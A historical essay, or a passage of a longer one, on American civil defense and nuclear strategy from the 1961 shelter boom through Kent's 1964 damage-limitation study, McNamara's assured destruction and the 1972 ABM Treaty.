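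Soviet statements are weak evidence of whether the Soviet government felt threatened by American shelters. Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the defense minister, called shelters "coffins and tombs prepared in advance". If he meant it, his government had no reason to feel threatened by them, but he could also have said it because he did feel threatened and wanted Americans to stop building.

Shelter publicity may also have helped prevention in a way that neither side of the dispute raised. *Unintended Protection Factor* (Heibel 2023), a master's thesis that draws on Chicago-area newspapers, argues that government shelter information taught Americans about fallout and so made them more skeptical of nuclear tests. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed in 1963. The tests were also spreading fallout, which could have made people skeptical anyway, so it is hard to say how much the shelter information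 added.

### Who could get in

Poorer households could not afford a $2,000 shelter. The administration saw the problem, and Kennedy's *Letter to the Members of the Committee on Civil Defense* (1961), written to a group of state governors that October, set a goal of fallout protection for every American. It promised advice on cheap, improvised shielding for those who couldn't afford costly structures. Officials suggested digging a hole in the backyard and roofing it with planks and sandbags, but people without a backyard couldn't do this. Meanwhile, the Army and Navy built shelters for Kennedy near his summer and winter homes, and the government was finishing a secret one for Congress under a West Virginia hotel.

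People with shelters had to decide what to do about neighbors without them. In August a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters he had put four rifles in his shelter, along with a tear-gas gun in case the neighbors got in first. A civil defense official in Riverside County, California, advised residents to pack pistols against refugees from Los Angeles. *Time* ran an article called "Gun Thy Neighbor?", and a Chicago suburbanite told the magazine he planned to mount a machine gun at the hatch of his shelter.

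L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest who had taught ethics at Georgetown University, defended this view in the magazine *America* in September. He argued that the Christian right of self-defense permits violence to protect one's life and goods equivalent to life, and he counted a shelter during a nuclear attack as such a good. He thought giving up one's place in it would be heroic, but that Christians have no duty to be heroic. He concluded that a man whose shelter is already full may shoot a neighbor who tries to break in, and that holding back would be "misguided charity".

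The Episcopal bishop of Washington, Angus Dun, called this "utterly immoral". Reinhold Niebuhr, probably the best-known Protestant theologian in the country, accused McHugh of "justifying murder". Billy Graham, the evangelist, said he felt responsible for his family first but didn't believe he could stay in a shelter while his neighbor had no protection.

McHugh's argument is weakest where he treats the neighbor as an attacker. Ordinary self-defense is against someone who threatens you, but the neighbor is running from the same fallout. The argument also depends on the shelter being so full that one more person would endanger everyone inside. That might be true over two weeks with limited food and air, but it is hard to judge at the door in a panic. Dun was appalled mainly by a policy that put "supreme emphasis on saving your own skin" and by people preparing in advance to push children out.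 One could agree with McHugh about the man at the hatch and still agree with Dun that the government shouldn't encourage a system that would put so many people in that position.

American Heritage credits the clergy with starting the collapse of the shelter boom. They did make shelters embarrassing, and a Milwaukee manufacturer advertised that it used unmarked trucks. But even at the height of the boom, for every homeowner who decided to build, at least a hundred did nothing. The Berlin crisis was also winding down by October, so it's difficult to tell how much the sermons reduced sales. By May 1962 one manufacturer estimated that about 600 others had gone out of business.

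Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked for Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy wished he had never said the things that started the dispute. According to the JFK Library (1961) transcript of Kennedy's November 29 news conference, he said that having the government build a shelter in each home would divert resources from the deterrent, and that the government would emphasize community shelters. Access to these doesn't depend on a family's income, and no family has to guard the door, but they can fill up or be in the wrong place. Martha Griffiths, a Michigan congresswoman, pointed out that most community shelters were downtown, so during a night attack they would save "nobody but skid row characters, drunks, a few people in hospitals" and perhaps the night shift at the newspapers.

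### The National Fallout Shelter Survey

The survey of existing buildings attracted much less attention than the backyard shelters but achieved far more. After engineers found usable space, officials asked the owners for permission to use it, then put up signs and delivered food, water and medical supplies. In November 1961, according to Time, McNamara expected the program to cover at most 50 million people. The count reached 60 million places by August 1962 and 110 million by the time Kennedy died in November 1963. Of these, 70 million were immediately usable and had their owners' approval, but the government had stocked only 14 million.

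The total somewhat overstates the program's progress, because the government relaxed its requirements after the Cuban missile crisis and began counting places that had previously failed. An unstocked basement would still block radiation, but people might have to leave it for water while the fallout was most dangerous.

The program was very cheap, however. Kennedy put the cost of marking and stocking at $3 to $4 a person, while Hoegh's 1958 plan would have cost $125. Suppose a shelter place has a one in five chance of saving a life if war comes, and the chance of war before the supplies spoil is 1 percent. At $4 a place, the government pays $2,000 for each life it can expect to save. At $125, it pays $62,500. These probabilities are invented, but changing them changes both results in the same proportion, so using existing basements remains about thirty times cheaper as long as the places are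 equally good. Even someone who thought war very unlikely could reasonably have paid for the survey, provided it didn't make war more likely.

### The shelter bill in Congress

Existing buildings could not provide enough shelter space in the right places. For fiscal 1963, the budget year beginning in July 1962, Kennedy requested $695 million. Part of this would pay schools, hospitals and other nonprofit institutions to include public shelters for 50 or more people in their buildings. That program needed a new law, and neither house of Congress held hearings in time. For programs it had already authorized, Congress provided about half as much money as the year before.

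Albert Thomas, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of civil defense money, didn't think shelters worked. He liked to recount a conversation with the mayor of Hamburg, who had concluded from the wartime bombing that people were safest outdoors. That is terrible advice against fallout, whatever its merits against conventional bombs. Thomas also considered stockpiles of medicine wasteful because the country already had drugstores.

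In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for several days nuclear war seemed close. People all over the country asked their local civil defense directors where to go. Some members of Congress regretted the recent cuts. Kennedy ordered shelters to be marked and stocked faster, and Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, dropped his opposition to hearings on the shelter bill.

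The hearings began in May 1963 under Edward Hébert of Louisiana, a skeptic who called one opponent of the bill after another. According to Blanchard, the subcommittee's members found much of the testimony from peace and religious groups fatuous, while Pittman answered the serious criticisms point by point. Blanchard worked for the civil defense agency, so he may be unfair to the critics, but the subcommittee did change its mind and vote for the bill. Hébert personally lobbied his colleagues for it, and the House passed it as H.R. 8200 in September.

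The passage of H.R. 8200 provided no money. The next month Thomas's subcommittee cut a request of $346.9 million to $87.8 million. Thomas said, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," and the subcommittee barred using any of the money to continue the survey and stocking or to put shelters in federal buildings.

In the Senate the bill went to a subcommittee under Henry Jackson, which held hearings that winter, after Kennedy's assassination. Pittman believed that most of the members supported it. But Jackson didn't want to act before the new president, Lyndon Johnson, and said he would put the bill off unless he had a clear sign that the administration wanted it. Pittman asked McNamara to get a short note signed at the White House, where it disappeared for several days. On March 2, 1964, Pittman was still telephoning from outside the committee room, and McGeorge Bundy, the national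 security adviser, promised to check with McNamara and call back. He never did. Jackson deferred the bill, which never became law, and Pittman resigned within days of the deferral.

### Money in and out of a crisis

| Fiscal year | Request | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $207.6 million (supplementary) | approved in full | Berlin crisis |
| 1963 | $695 million | about half the previous year's amount | Berlin crisis over |
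| 1964 | $346.9 million | House subcommittee cut it to $87.8 million | a year after the Cuban crisis |
| 1965 | $358 million | $105.2 million | shelter bill deferred |

Kennedy wrote in his 1962 letter, three months before the Cuban missile crisis, that people pay attention to civil defense when a crisis is near and let it "recede from the forefront of our concern" when the crisis seems distant. The timing of the funding requests mattered as much as the size of the scare. Congress considered the Berlin request while people were frightened. The Cuban crisis was more dangerous, but it was over in days, and a year had passed by the time Thomas voted on the next large request. Truman's civil defense agency had the same problem with its first budget in 1951.

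A shelter system takes years to build, so a government that pays for it only during emergencies will tend to get the parts it can finish quickly. The United States put up signs and stocked crackers in existing basements, but it didn't build the new shelters in schools and hospitals that were supposed to fill the gaps.

To spare his staff's morale, Pittman drafted a public explanation for deferring H.R. 8200, which said that Congress should decide on shelters and missile defense together. This was mostly a cover story, but the two were connected. An attacker could avoid missile defenses by exploding bombs upwind of a city, beyond the defenses' range, and letting the fallout drift in. In a November 1963 paper on its shelter program, the Department of Defense (1963) had already stopped calling civil defense insurance and described its main requirement as limiting damage from large attacks. That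 put shelters in direct competition with missile defenses and counterforce weapons, and McNamara's analysts were starting to compare how many lives each would save for the same money.

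## The 1964 study of what limiting damage would cost

In a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, McNamara proposed fighting a nuclear war somewhat as countries had fought earlier wars. Under this "no cities" doctrine, a form of counterforce, American missiles and bombers would respond to a Soviet attack on NATO by attacking Soviet forces rather than cities. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy the cities later, which would give Soviet leaders a strong reason to spare American ones.

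Figures from a Pentagon study two years later show how many lives the offer could have saved. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated that an attack with 6,400 megatons on military targets and nothing on cities would kill about 10 percent of Americans if everyone had a fallout shelter, and 30 percent without a shelter program. An attack with only 2,000 megatons, aimed entirely at people, would kill 33 percent with shelters and 53 percent without. The estimates for the attack on military targets are somewhat optimistic, because the analysts assumed that the Soviets would also spare military targets next to big cities.

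McNamara moved away from the doctrine within about a year. Soviet spokesmen publicly rejected it, with obvious reason. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles, and under the doctrine it was supposed to hold back the ones aimed at cities while the United States destroyed them in their silos. McNamara wrote in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum on his nuclear budget, that American missiles would limit damage best if the Soviets waited an hour or more before attacking cities, and that bombers would help only if the Soviets waited at least eight hours.

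The Air Force gave McNamara another reason by citing the doctrine in its requests for more weapons. Every new Soviet missile was a new target, so a force sized by counting targets had no natural limit. McNamara needed another way to decide how much damage limitation to buy, and in 1964 he got one from Glenn Kent, an Air Force general.

### How Kent's team divided the money

Kent worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, recalls walking out of a large study of 18 separate nuclear issues because it had no method for settling any of them. He wanted to combine the issues about limiting damage and ask how best to spend a given sum across all of them. Brown told him to do it himself.

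*Damage Limiting* (1964), a first version by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, came out on January 21. McNamara liked it enough to order detailed studies from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Office of Civil Defense. Kent's team combined the results in the longer study of September 8.

The team first identified what there was to protect. A contractor used the census to draw circles with a five-mile radius, roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would destroy. He ranked them by population and by manufacturing value added, which is what factories add to the value of their materials. The top two circles were in Manhattan, and only one of the top ten was in California. The team expected more than half of the 210 million Americans of 1970 to live in just 53 metropolitan areas, so the concentration of people mattered a great deal.

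Next, the team assumed that the Soviet planner knew everything about the American defenses and aimed to kill as many people as possible. Suppose it takes 20 missiles to get through the defenses of a city of 2 million people. The attacker kills 100,000 people per missile there, so he'll first attack every undefended town where one missile kills more than that. Defending the biggest cities against missiles therefore shifts part of the attack to smaller ones. In the January study, a $9 billion defense of 15 target areas saved about 8 percent of the population if the Soviets planned this way, and up to 22 percent if they attacked the most valuable cities first regardless of the defenses.

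The Soviet planner could also change the missiles. Against a defended city, he replaced one 10-megaton warhead with five small ones and 22 decoys. If he expected an American attack on his silos, he bought a larger number of smaller missiles. But he couldn't move money between missiles, submarines and bombers. Kent's team fixed that mix in advance, arguing that the United States would redesign its defenses if the Soviets put everything into one kind of weapon.

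The last step was to divide the American money. Each program has diminishing returns, since the first missile defense site protects New York and the fortieth protects a much smaller city. The best division is reached when the last dollar spent on each program saves the same number of lives. Otherwise, the planner could save more people by moving a dollar from one program to another. In one case in the September study, for example, offsetting one more Soviet missile cost $80 million through missile defense and $38 million through an attack on its silo. The planner should shift money to the silo attack until the two costs are equal. Kent's team found the best division by plotting a curve for each program and measuring its slope with a ruler.

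The same reasoning nearly got Kent demoted. He wanted to aim one missile warhead at each Soviet silo and assumed that it had a 60 percent chance of destroying it. A second warhead would raise that chance by 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points. The Air Force's representative on the study wanted two warheads per silo and complained that Kent should have given each a 90 percent chance. But at 90 percent, the second warhead would add only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percentage points, and would hardly be worth buying. The representative complained to LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, who opened a meeting by saying he intended to demote Kent to colonel. Kent explained the arithmetic, and LeMay ended the meeting and left.

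The division of money was less exact than the method suggests. Spending $6.4 billion on anti-submarine warfare and $8.8 billion on offensive missiles did almost exactly as well as spending $10 billion on the first and $5.4 billion on the second. Doubling the cost of any one program raised the total cost by at most about 25 percent, because the planner could buy more of the others.

### Seventy percent survival

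The best-known result is Kent's estimate of the cost of keeping 70 percent of Americans alive in a war in the 1970s. If the Soviet Union spent $37 billion on its forces ($12 billion on land-based missiles, $16 billion on missile submarines and $9 billion on bombers), the United States would need to spend $28 billion.

| American program | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Fallout shelters | 5.2 |
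| Missile defense | 12.8 |
| Offensive missiles | about 6 |
| Anti-submarine warfare | about 1 |
| Bomber defense | about 3 |
| Total | 28 |

Dividing 28 by 37 gives a ratio of about 0.8. A separate table in the September study lists an American cost of $31.4 billion against the same threat and a ratio of 0.85. At 90 percent survival the published ratio was 1.7, which implies a cost of more than $60 billion. Much of the increase comes from countering submarines. Up to about 75 percent survival, it was cheaper to rely on missile defenses to stop the submarines' missiles. Above that, the plan required finding and sinking the submarines, and the anti-submarine budget rose from about $2 billion to about $15 billion.

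Even if everything worked, 30 percent of the population, or 63 million people, would die. The 70 percent survival figure also depends on a favorable order of events. The United States attacks the Soviet bomber bases, the submarines in port, and the silos while every missile is still inside, and the Soviets then retaliate against cities with whatever is left. If the Soviets instead strike first and fire everything at cities, survival falls by about 14 percentage points, or another 29 million deaths. The $6 billion of offensive missiles would then have no effect, because they would hit empty silos.

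Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's office of systems analysis, had made this objection. He argued that the United States would not strike first, so it should plan on no warheads against silos. Kent answered that one warhead per silo was worth buying even if only a fifth of the silos still held a missile, and Enthoven accepted this. It's a reasonable hedge, but an American force able to attack every silo would look the same from Moscow whether it was meant as a hedge or for a first strike.

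### Average and marginal ratios

At a ratio of 0.8, the defender spends 80 cents for each dollar the attacker spends. Kent nevertheless writes that the ratio was bad for the United States, and that "at the margin, it was always cheaper to create damage than to limit damage". The 0.8 is an average that compares the two sides' total spending, so it can favor the defender even if the marginal ratio favors the attacker. The marginal ratio, which compares only what each side adds, is the one that matters in an arms race.

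The September study has enough information to work this out, because Kent's team estimated the cost of the American response to many Soviet forces, including the $37 billion force and the same force with another $12 billion of land-based missiles.

| | Soviet cost | US cost, 70 percent survival | US cost, 85 percent survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original force | $37 billion | $31.4 billion | $51.6 billion |
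| More land-based missiles | $49 billion | $47.4 billion | $77.0 billion |
| Increase | $12 billion | $16.0 billion | $25.4 billion |
| Marginal ratio | | 1.3 | 2.1 |

At 70 percent survival, the average ratio is still below 1 after the Soviet increase (47.4 divided by 49 is 0.97), but the United States pays $1.33 for each additional Soviet dollar. The $1.33 might be too low, because the table compares two American programs that were each designed from scratch for a different threat, while a government that had already built the first program would have to adapt it.

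The January study had listed both kinds of ratio, and they depended heavily on how the Soviets deployed their missiles. If the Soviets grouped three missiles at each site, so that one American warhead could destroy all three, the marginal ratio was 0.9 at both 69 and 75 percent survival. If they put one missile at each site, it was 2 at 69 percent and 3 at 75 percent. The existing Soviet hardened sites had three silos each, but McNamara's analysts already expected the next big missile, the SS-9, to have one launcher per site.

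### Kent's explanation of the low ratios

Kent later wrote that the published ratios were wrong because they used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, which understated the problem. When his team assumed that Soviet missiles and submarines cost about as much as American ones, the ratio became roughly 2:1 at 70 percent survival and "probably 6:1" at 90 percent. He recalls that these were the figures McNamara saw.

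The published study, however, already used American prices. Its section on costs says the Pentagon comptroller priced Soviet weapons "with U.S. dollars from U.S. manufacturers", which is the correction Kent describes. An exchange-rate correction also can't account for both changes in the ratios. Raising 0.8 to 2 requires dividing Soviet costs by 2.5, which would raise 1.7 to about 4.3, not 6.

The study itself contains better explanations for the low averages. Kent's team counted expensive submarines and bombers in the Soviet total, though they did relatively little damage per dollar. The team estimated that a $25 billion force of only land-based missiles would have been about as dangerous as the mixed $37 billion force, and the average ratio against the cheaper force is about 1.3. The team also left out most of what the United States had already spent, so it counted the Navy's existing destroyers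 and submarines as free.

The origin of the 2:1 and 6:1 ratios is less clear. The January study's marginal ratio of 2 at 69 percent survival is close to the first. The September study also has ratios of 2.0 and 5.9, but for the reverse problem, in which the Soviet Union tries to save 60 or 80 percent of its own people from American missiles. Kent wrote more than forty years later and admits he had misplaced many of the graphs. He may have mixed up some of these numbers, or the revised charts may have existed and been lost.

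The disagreement has little effect on McNamara's conclusion. In his memorandum as Secretary of Defense, he gave no ratio but wrote that if the United States tried to protect 80 percent or more of its people and the Soviets chose to prevent it, the extra cost to them would be "substantially less than the extra cost to us". The September table supports this without any ruble correction. The more precise claim that the United States would have to outspend the Soviets by six to one depends on Kent's memory.

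### Fallout shelters came first

All these ratios are for a complete defense, with missile defenses, interceptors and an attack on Soviet silos, so they are a poor guide to fallout shelters alone. The team bought shelters first in every allocation for 70 percent survival and above, and included them in all but the least ambitious programs and the smallest attacks. The September study priced 240 million shelter places at $5.2 billion, or about $22 each. The federal government would pay $2.9 billion, and states, towns and private owners the rest. The shelters would save 20 to 30 percent of the population, or 40 to 60 million people, over a very wide range of attacks.

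The January study shows how quickly the returns fell after that. In this case, 400 Soviet missiles hit cities and another 5,000 megatons fall on military targets. The last column divides the cost of each step by the number of additional people it saves if the war happens.

| Civil defense program | Total cost | Share surviving | Cost per additional life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond existing buildings | none | 30 percent | |
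| 70 million fallout shelter places | $70 million | 38 percent | about $4 |
| Fallout shelters for everyone | $5.8 billion | 52 percent | about $195 |
| The same, with blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58 percent | about $825 |
| The same, with blast shelters in the 100 largest | $22.4 billion | 60 percent | about $1,480 |

The second row is roughly what the National Fallout Shelter Survey was already doing, and the third would have required new shelters as well. With the fallout shelters in place, the first $9.3 billion spent on missile defense raised survival from 52 to 58 percent, at about $740 for each additional life saved.

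Fallout shelters alone also pass the test that the complete defense fails. They raise the number of Soviet missiles on cities needed to kill half the population from 100 to 450. At the study's price of $25 million per reliable missile, the additional 350 would cost the Soviets $8.75 billion. The shelters would cost the United States $5.8 billion, so the ratio of American to Soviet costs is about 0.7. Adding the $9.3 billion of missile defense would require the Soviets to buy only another 170 missiles, for $4.25 billion, so the ratio for that step is 2.2.

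This calculation leaves out attacks on silos, and it assumes that the Soviets would have to build the additional missiles specially, when they might have built many of them anyway. But the Secretary of Defense's memorandum put the entire Soviet force of intercontinental missiles at around 250 in mid-1965, so another 350 would have been a big effort. Kent's work is usually summarized as showing that the attacker could always cancel out the defense for less money. That is a fair summary of his results for Nike-X, the missile defense the Army wanted to build, but not for basement shelters.

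The order of purchase also mattered for missile defense. When Kent's team tested spending an entire $15 billion on missile and bomber defenses and nothing on shelters, a little more industry was protected but many fewer people were, because the defended cities were still exposed to fallout. So in March 1964, when Pittman's cover story was that Congress was waiting to decide on shelters and missile defense together, the Pentagon already had a study showing that shelters were worth buying with or without missile defense.

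### Why the team dropped blast shelters

The case for blast shelters was much less clear. The most effective program in the September study would have given people in city centers shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch of pressure, people in the suburbs shelters rated at 30, and everyone else fallout shelters. It would have cost $43.1 billion. For the same money, blast shelters would have saved about as many people as missile defense in attacks of 8,000 megatons or more on cities, as long as 90 percent of the places were full when the bombs exploded. Missile defense would have saved more people in smaller attacks.

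The team doubted that so many people would reach the shelters in time. If only half the places were full, another 10 percent of the population would die. Survivors might also be trapped under the rubble of a collapsed city. Missile defense prevents some of the explosions, and the team also thought smaller attacks were more likely.

Kent gives most weight to the fact that missile defense protects factories as well as people, while blast shelters protect only people. When the two saved about the same number of lives, he chose missile defense. The Office of Civil Defense's contractors never accepted this decision and kept challenging it.

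They had a decent case. Kent himself says that at higher levels of spending, blast shelters gave at least as good a return in lives saved as missile defense. If so, he was giving up some lives to protect industry, and a president, more than an analyst, should decide how many lives a factory is worth. The team also worried more about people failing to reach their shelters than about interceptors failing to hit warheads, even though nobody had ever tested a missile defense in a war. Interceptors, unlike shelters, also had to distinguish warheads from decoys. The team calculated that if the missile and bomber defenses around cities failed, an additional 4 to 20 percent of the population would be lost, depending on the budget.

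The September study lacked the data to determine whether combining blast shelters in smaller cities with missile defense in the largest ones would work better than missile defense alone, though some early calculations suggested it might.

### Assured destruction

Kent recalls that McNamara responded to the results by saying the United States would probably not win this race and should avoid it. McNamara added that a damage-limiting strategy would be politically difficult to sustain, because critics would point out that 70 percent survival still meant more than 60 million dead. He suggested negotiating limits on nationwide defenses instead, an idea that eventually led to the ABM Treaty of 1972.

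In his declassified memorandum for fiscal years 1966 to 1970, McNamara named two objectives: assured destruction and, if war came anyway, damage limitation. The memorandum must date from late 1964, since it was written to prepare the budget that went to Congress the following January and uses the September study's price for fallout shelters. It therefore contradicts Kent, who said that McNamara's 1963 memorandum on nuclear forces had included damage limitation as an objective and the 1964 one quietly left it out.

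Kent may have been thinking of a later memorandum, or of how little money followed. His memory does have some basis, because McNamara put assured destruction first and held that the United States had to meet that objective in full. Damage limitation had to compete with everything else the government might buy, and the government could decide how much to spend on it "only by carefully weighing the costs against expected benefits." Once the forces for assured destruction were in place, the Air Force would have to justify each additional missile by the American lives it would save.

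McNamara also revised his 1963 standard for deterrence, which was the destruction of 30 percent of the population and half of industry. He now set it at 55 million people, about 25 percent of the population, and more than two-thirds of industrial capacity. By 1968 his public figures were a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. He conceded that nobody could say exactly how much destruction it takes to deter.

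The numbers reflected Soviet geography more than the psychology of Soviet leaders. The September study gives the megatonnage the United States would have to deliver on Soviet cities in 1970 to kill a given share of the population, assuming the Soviets had fallout shelters and another 2,500 megatons fell on military targets.

| Share of Soviet population killed | Megatons delivered on cities |
|---|---|
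| 10 percent | 50 |
| 20 percent | 325 |
| 30 percent | 790 |
| 40 percent | 1,625 |
| 50 percent | about 5,500 |

After killing about 30 percent of the population, the attacker would run out of large cities and have to bomb small towns. Doubling the attack from 790 to 1,625 megatons would kill only another tenth of the population, and killing the next tenth would take more than three times as much again. Industry was much more concentrated, and about half of it would be destroyed by the time 10 percent of the population was dead. A standard of around 25 percent was therefore a convenient place to stop buying missiles. This doesn't prove that 25 percent was enough to deter an attack, or that half as much wouldn't have been.

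Assured destruction also changed how Americans thought about Soviet defenses. Kent's team calculated that if the Soviets built their own version of Nike-X, the United States could restore the damage its missiles could do by spending about $7 on submarine missiles for every $10 the Soviets spent. McNamara assumed that the Soviets would respond to an American defense in the same way, "possibly because they viewed it as threatening their assured destruction capability". On this view, if the United States built defenses to save lives, the Soviets would build more missiles, and a war would kill just as many Americans as before, at greater expense.

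### The case for limiting damage anyway

Kent's team had reached a less gloomy conclusion in print. The summary of the September study opens by saying that the United States could "within reasonable costs and with appropriate choices" maintain a significant ability to limit damage and still be able to destroy the Soviet Union. If both sides spent the same amount, 70 to 75 percent of Americans would survive Soviet retaliation. Supporters of shelters and missile defenses could quote this study as easily as McNamara could.

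They could also question whether the cost-exchange ratio was the right test. The team warned that its ratios did not measure the relative strain on the two economies. The American economy was about twice the size of the Soviet one, so at a ratio of 2:1 the race would cost each country about the same share of its income. The ratio also matters only if the Soviets respond. McNamara had described what would happen if they chose to counter an American defense, but he did not know whether they would. If they spent the money on something else, even a defense with a terrible ratio would save the people it was designed to save.

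McNamara's position on a complete defense is still the stronger one. The United States would have had to spend tens of billions of dollars before learning whether the Soviets would respond, and they had strong reason to respond. A superpower whose retaliatory force is becoming useless is unlikely to accept that just because the exchange rate is only 1.3.

Kent's study supported the advocates of fallout shelters. His team, whose members came from the armed services, found that a full shelter program would save about as many lives as Romm's civil defense office claimed. McNamara listed shelters for the entire population as one of the six major issues in his memorandum, at $5.2 billion, compared with $8 billion to $24 billion for Nike-X. Congress had given civil defense $105.2 million for the current year, and at that rate the federal share of the shelters alone would have taken 28 years to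 fund. Looking back on his study, Kent wrote that the operation had been a success but the patient had died. The programs that were not carried out included fallout shelters, the only one that every serious version of the study had recommended.

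## The ABM Treaty, counterforce and evacuation planning, 1967 to 1980

McNamara had decided in 1964 that the United States should avoid a race between its defenses and Soviet missiles, but by the end of 1966 such a race was becoming harder to avoid. The Soviet Union had begun building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs wanted to defend 25 American cities with Nike-X, and the State Department's Office of the Historian names them as the main promoters of ABM under Johnson. Congress had just voted about $168 million to prepare for production.

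### Why McNamara opposed a heavy defense

*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared two versions of Nike-X. Both would cover the whole country with Spartan, a long-range missile meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and use Sprint, a short-range missile, to intercept any that got through. The lighter version would provide Sprints for 25 cities and cost $9.9 billion, while the heavier one would provide them for 50 cities and cost $19.4 billion. McNamara expected the actual costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

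He then estimated how many Americans would die in a war in 1976. In one set of estimates he assumed that the Soviets would not respond to the American defense, and in the other that they would add 200 mobile missiles to overcome the lighter version or 650 to overcome the heavier one.

| American deaths (millions) | No defense | 25 cities | 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets strike first, no added missiles | 100 | 15 | 10 |
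| Soviets strike first, added missiles | | 90 | 75 |
| US strikes first, no added missiles | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| US strikes first, added missiles | | 75 | 70 |

McNamara thought Soviet planners would worry most about an American first strike. The heavier defense would cut the number of Americans the Soviet Union could kill in retaliation from 80 million to 5 million, and he considered it virtually certain that the Soviets would build more missiles to prevent this.

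McNamara's cost figures are less one-sided than his conclusion. What the Soviets would have to spend to offset an American defense depended on how many Americans they thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, they could offset $4 of American defense with $1. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara's own standard for deterring the Soviet Union was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of its population, which for the United States would be roughly 44 to 55 million people. If Soviet leaders thought as he did, they would have to spend at least as much as the Americans, so his case depended more on their determination to offset the defense than on any cost advantage.

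He also wrote that a defense would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense". Yet he estimated that the heavier defense would still save 25 million people from a Soviet first strike after the Soviets had added their 650 missiles. This estimate assumed that Nike-X would work well, but nobody knew how it would cope with decoys or whether programmers could write software for every kind of attack. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including those of the American interceptors, could also blind the radars.

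### The September 1967 speech

Johnson had McNamara explain all this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at their summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Kosygin replied that there was nothing provocative about the Soviet system, according to Gwertzman's (1967) Washington *Star* report, *U.S. to Build Missile Defense But Still Wants Arms Controls*.

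McNamara made the argument publicly in San Francisco on September 18. He called the Soviet response he expected the "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the transcript in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He said a heavy shield would cost about $40 billion and that an enemy could defeat it by sending more warheads or dummies than there were interceptors.

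Then he announced that the United States would build a missile defense anyway, a $5 billion "thin" system, soon named Sentinel, against the few missiles China might have by the mid-1970s. Pentagon officials told Gwertzman that those missiles could kill 5 to 10 million Americans without a defense and fewer than a million with one.

Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair. He worked in the Pentagon at the time and gives a mostly political explanation. Johnson didn't want to fight the Joint Chiefs and Congress over missile defense before an election, and McNamara wanted to give them as little as possible. Senator William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long". Others hoped to trade it away. A RAND expert told Time, in *The Missing Card*, that a country needs cards to play in negotiations and that the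 United States had been missing this one.

The best evidence for action and reaction came from the American side. The United States had already spent about $1.2 billion on helping its missiles get past defenses and was preparing to put three separately aimed warheads on each new Minuteman missile, partly as a hedge against a Soviet ABM system that barely existed. The evidence from the Soviet side was weaker. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) reported "no evidence of Soviet restraint in any field" and suggested that Moscow wanted the Americans to postpone their defenses while it caught up in missiles. Soviet missile building had accelerated before the United States had any defense to react to. McNamara could still be right that an American defense would make the buildup worse, but leaving American cities undefended was clearly not enough to stop it.

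### From Sentinel to the treaty

Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities, and many people in the suburbs objected. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would first protect Minuteman silos. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a plan for 12 sites. That August the Senate split evenly over Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favor.

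Wildavsky (1969) noticed in *The Politics of ABM* that the dispute over missile defense had reversed many people's positions on nuclear deterrence. Supporters of missile defense had mostly believed in deterrence but were now attacking it, and many of their opponents on the left were defending it after having distrusted it.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at first held a view similar to Kahn's. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was probably not in the American interest, because it would make the Soviets better able to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the amount of damage the Soviets could do would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis.

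But Congress was reluctant to pay for a large system, and the Soviets were more willing to limit defenses than the White House expected. In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that Kissinger made the offer expecting a refusal, which would have helped him ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviets were interested, and the CIA noted that summer that they had already scaled back the Moscow system, probably because they realized that a determined attack could overwhelm it.

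Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on May 26, 1972. The State Department (1972) explained in a letter to Nixon that neither country could build a nationwide defense or the base for one. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A site could extend 150 kilometers from its center, and the centers of a country's two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that it could not combine them into one large regional defense. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The United States had to abandon the site it had started in Montana but could finish the one in North Dakota. A protocol in 1974 cut the allowance to one site each, and Congress soon shut down the North Dakota site.

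By then Kissinger had adopted McNamara's argument. He told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defenses "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". This prediction did not come true in the 1970s. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Americans had developed multiple warheads partly to beat Soviet defenses, and they kept deploying them even after the treaty had largely removed that reason. The Soviets followed, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the decade. Supporters of the treaty could plausibly argue that the arsenals would have grown even faster if each side had also been trying to overcome a nationwide defense, though nobody can check this.

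The treaty did not restrict shelters, but Blanchard thinks it was probably the deciding factor in Nixon's refusal to fund a stronger civil defense program, because protecting the population seemed inconsistent with an agreement meant to keep both countries safe by leaving them vulnerable. He may be right, but the budget had been falling since 1964. Under Nixon it stayed at about $80 million a year while inflation reduced what that could buy. The government stopped stocking shelters and let local officials spend more of the money on preparing for floods and storms.

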